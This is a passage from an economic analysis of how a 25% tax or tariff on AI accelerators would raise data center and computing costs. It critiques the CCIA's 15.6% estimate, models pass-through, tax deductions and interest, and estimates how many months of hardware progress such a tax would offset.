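With full pass-through, a 25% tax on accelerators adds $3.9 billion, or 10%, to the construction cost. The yearly cost rises by a slightly larger share, 11%, because chips don't last as long as buildings. That is about $0.9 billion a year on top of $8.5 billion. The increase would be about 12% if the servers lasted only three years, or 10% if they lasted seven.

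Epoch AI assumes that the data center pays no sales tax on its equipment, because most states exempt such equipment. A federal excise would therefore tax hardware that many states have chosen not to tax.

### Would a 25% tariff add 15.6% to the cost of data centers?

The January 2026 tariff exempts chips for American data centers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants to keep this exemption, published the best-known estimate of this kind. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) calculates the cost of ending the exemption and extending the tariff to servers.

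Its central figure comes from multiplying three numbers, 78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%.

| Input | CCIA's figure | Basis | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment's share of data center spending | 78% | A market report on 2024 | 58% to 69% in estimates for a gigawatt |
| Share of that equipment imported | 80% | Middle of a World Trade Organization range of 70% to 90% | More than 95% of servers |
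| Tariff rate | 25% | Current tariff | |
| Pass-through rate | About 1 | Assumption | |

The 78% seems high for a new AI data center because it covers data centers of every kind, and one year's spending may include new servers for old buildings. The 80% seems low, since CCIA cites the figure of more than 95% for servers. The two problems roughly cancel out, and using 68% and 95% instead gives about 16%.

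CCIA's figure is higher than the 10% calculated above for an excise on accelerators, mainly because the tariff also covers ordinary processors, networking and storage. It therefore applies to 62% of the total cost, compared with 41% for accelerators alone. An excise on complete systems would add 17%, slightly more than CCIA's tariff, because it would also apply to American-made equipment.

The pass-through assumption matters much more. CCIA expects pass-through to approach 100% because the supply chain is highly consolidated and American buyers have no domestic alternative. The lack of alternatives is a fair reason to expect high pass-through, but consolidation isn't, because a monopolist may pass on less than half of an ad valorem tax.

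| Pass-through rate | Rise in data center cost on CCIA's tax base |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% |
| 0.9, as in most studies of the 2025 tariffs | 13.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.3 | 4.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

The earlier model gave a pass-through rate of 0.3 for a country that buys 70% of the world's chips, if total supply is fixed and the price clears the market. If Nvidia rations its chips, CCIA's assumption of nearly full pass-through is more realistic, though a 25% tariff might well push the American price above the market-clearing level.

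CCIA also assumes that the tariff would lead companies to cancel, delay beyond 2030 or move abroad 10% of the data centers that hyperscalers pay for themselves, 40% of those that specialist developers build mostly with borrowed money, and 20% of the rest. Weighted by planned spending, these shares average about 20%, or $450 billion of construction between 2026 and 2030.

The $90 billion a year in the title comes from those lost projects. The tariff itself would cost about $70 billion a year before any cancellations. CCIA explains that projects built with borrowed money are more vulnerable to cost increases because their investors typically expect returns of 11% to 19% a year, but it doesn't derive the 10%, 40% and 20% from how companies have responded to past increases. Those three figures are guesses, though the 15.6% doesn't depend on them.

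The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. If American companies gave up a fifth of their planned data centers, sellers would have many more chips to sell elsewhere. They could keep prices unchanged only if other customers would buy those chips at the current price. In that case the world would have about as much computing power as before, with less of it in the United States.

CCIA estimates that the 25% tariff would add only about 4.7% to costs if it applied to imported chips but not to imported servers. Most accelerators reach American data centers inside servers, so an excise on loose chips alone would miss them.

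### Income tax and interest

A company can normally deduct the cost of its equipment from its taxable profit, and an excise included in the price becomes part of that cost. At the 21% federal rate, a cloud company that paid an extra $3.9 billion for its gigawatt would eventually save about $0.8 billion in income tax, leaving a net cost of $3.1 billion. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years and could earn 10% on its money elsewhere, the saving would be worth about $0.6 billion today.

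Deducting the excise lowers its after-tax cost from $3.9 billion to $3.1 billion. The increase is still 10%, because the company also deducts the original $38 billion, which brings that cost down to about $30 billion. If Congress made the excise nondeductible, the company would pay the full $3.9 billion, and its after-tax cost would rise by 13%.

A developer with no taxable profit saves nothing from the deduction at first, though it can usually set its losses against profits in later years. If the developer rents chips from a cloud company, the cloud company gets the deduction.

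Interest works in a similar way. According to Epoch AI, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems that Anthropic will lease for five years. The interest rate is 5.75% on the largest part of the loan, which Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on a smaller part without that backing.

If a buyer also borrowed the $3.9 billion of excise and repaid it in five equal yearly installments, it would pay $4.6 billion in total at 5.75% interest, or about $4.9 billion at 8.5%. Adding this interest to the 11% increase in training costs would count it twice, because the untaxed part of the hardware cost also carries interest and the 44% share already allows for a return on the investment.

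The tax could raise costs by a larger percentage if it also made borrowing more expensive, for example because lenders thought the higher price left the borrower with less room for error. A rise in the interest rate from 5.75% to 8.5% would increase the yearly payments on all the hardware by about 8%, as much as a 13% excise on the accelerators would with full pass-through. A heavy borrower's credit rating may therefore affect its costs as much as a moderate chip tax.

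### When the budget can't grow

If a developer has a fixed computing budget, an 11% rise in the price of computing cuts the amount it can buy by 9.9%, since 1 ÷ 1.11 is about 0.901. At the central share, a 25% tax with full pass-through would reduce what a budget of $50 billion a year can buy to what $45 billion buys now. If the developer rented at twice the owner's cost, accelerators would be only 22% of its bill, and the same budget would buy what about $47 billion buys now.

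| Tax rate, r = 1 | Rise in the price of computing | Less computing from a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 11% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 22% | 18.0% |

A 10% reduction in computing is small compared with the growth of frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that pace, a developer whose next run was 9.9% smaller would reach the original size a little over three weeks later, provided its budget kept growing as before.

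If chip companies still sell every chip they make, developers can't all lose a tenth of their computing at once. When supply is fixed, a developer with a tight budget buys fewer chips, and a developer with more money buys the ones the first gave up. The tax then changes who trains the largest models more than how much training takes place.

### How many months of hardware progress would a tax undo?

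Buyers get more computing power per dollar each year, and the tax would offset some of that gain. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing power each year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

If the tax raises the chip price by a fraction x, making up for it takes 12 × ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(1.49) months of progress.

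| Tax rate | Months if r is 0.5 | Months if r is 1 | Range for r = 1, from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 6.7 | 5.3 to 8.7 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 12.2 | 9.6 to 15.8 |

Under a 25% tax with full pass-through, buyers would therefore reach each level of computing per dollar about seven months later than they would without the tax. The delay would last as long as the tax did. Chips would keep improving at the same rate unless the tax reduced chip companies' research spending.

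Growth has been very uneven around that average. Computing per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Offsetting a 25% price increase would take almost four years at the slower rate and about four months at the faster one. A tax that began just before a new generation of chips would be much less noticeable than one that began just after.

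The figures also stop at the end of 2025, before expensive memory pushed up server prices. If computing power per dollar has grown more slowly since then, the same tax would undo more months of progress. The figures measure the chips' theoretical peak speed, which real workloads don't reach.

The delay looks shorter for users of AI, who benefit from better software as well as better chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. With full pass-through at every stage, a 25% chip tax would raise the cost of serving by 10%, and at that rate of decline users would wait two to three weeks longer for any given price.
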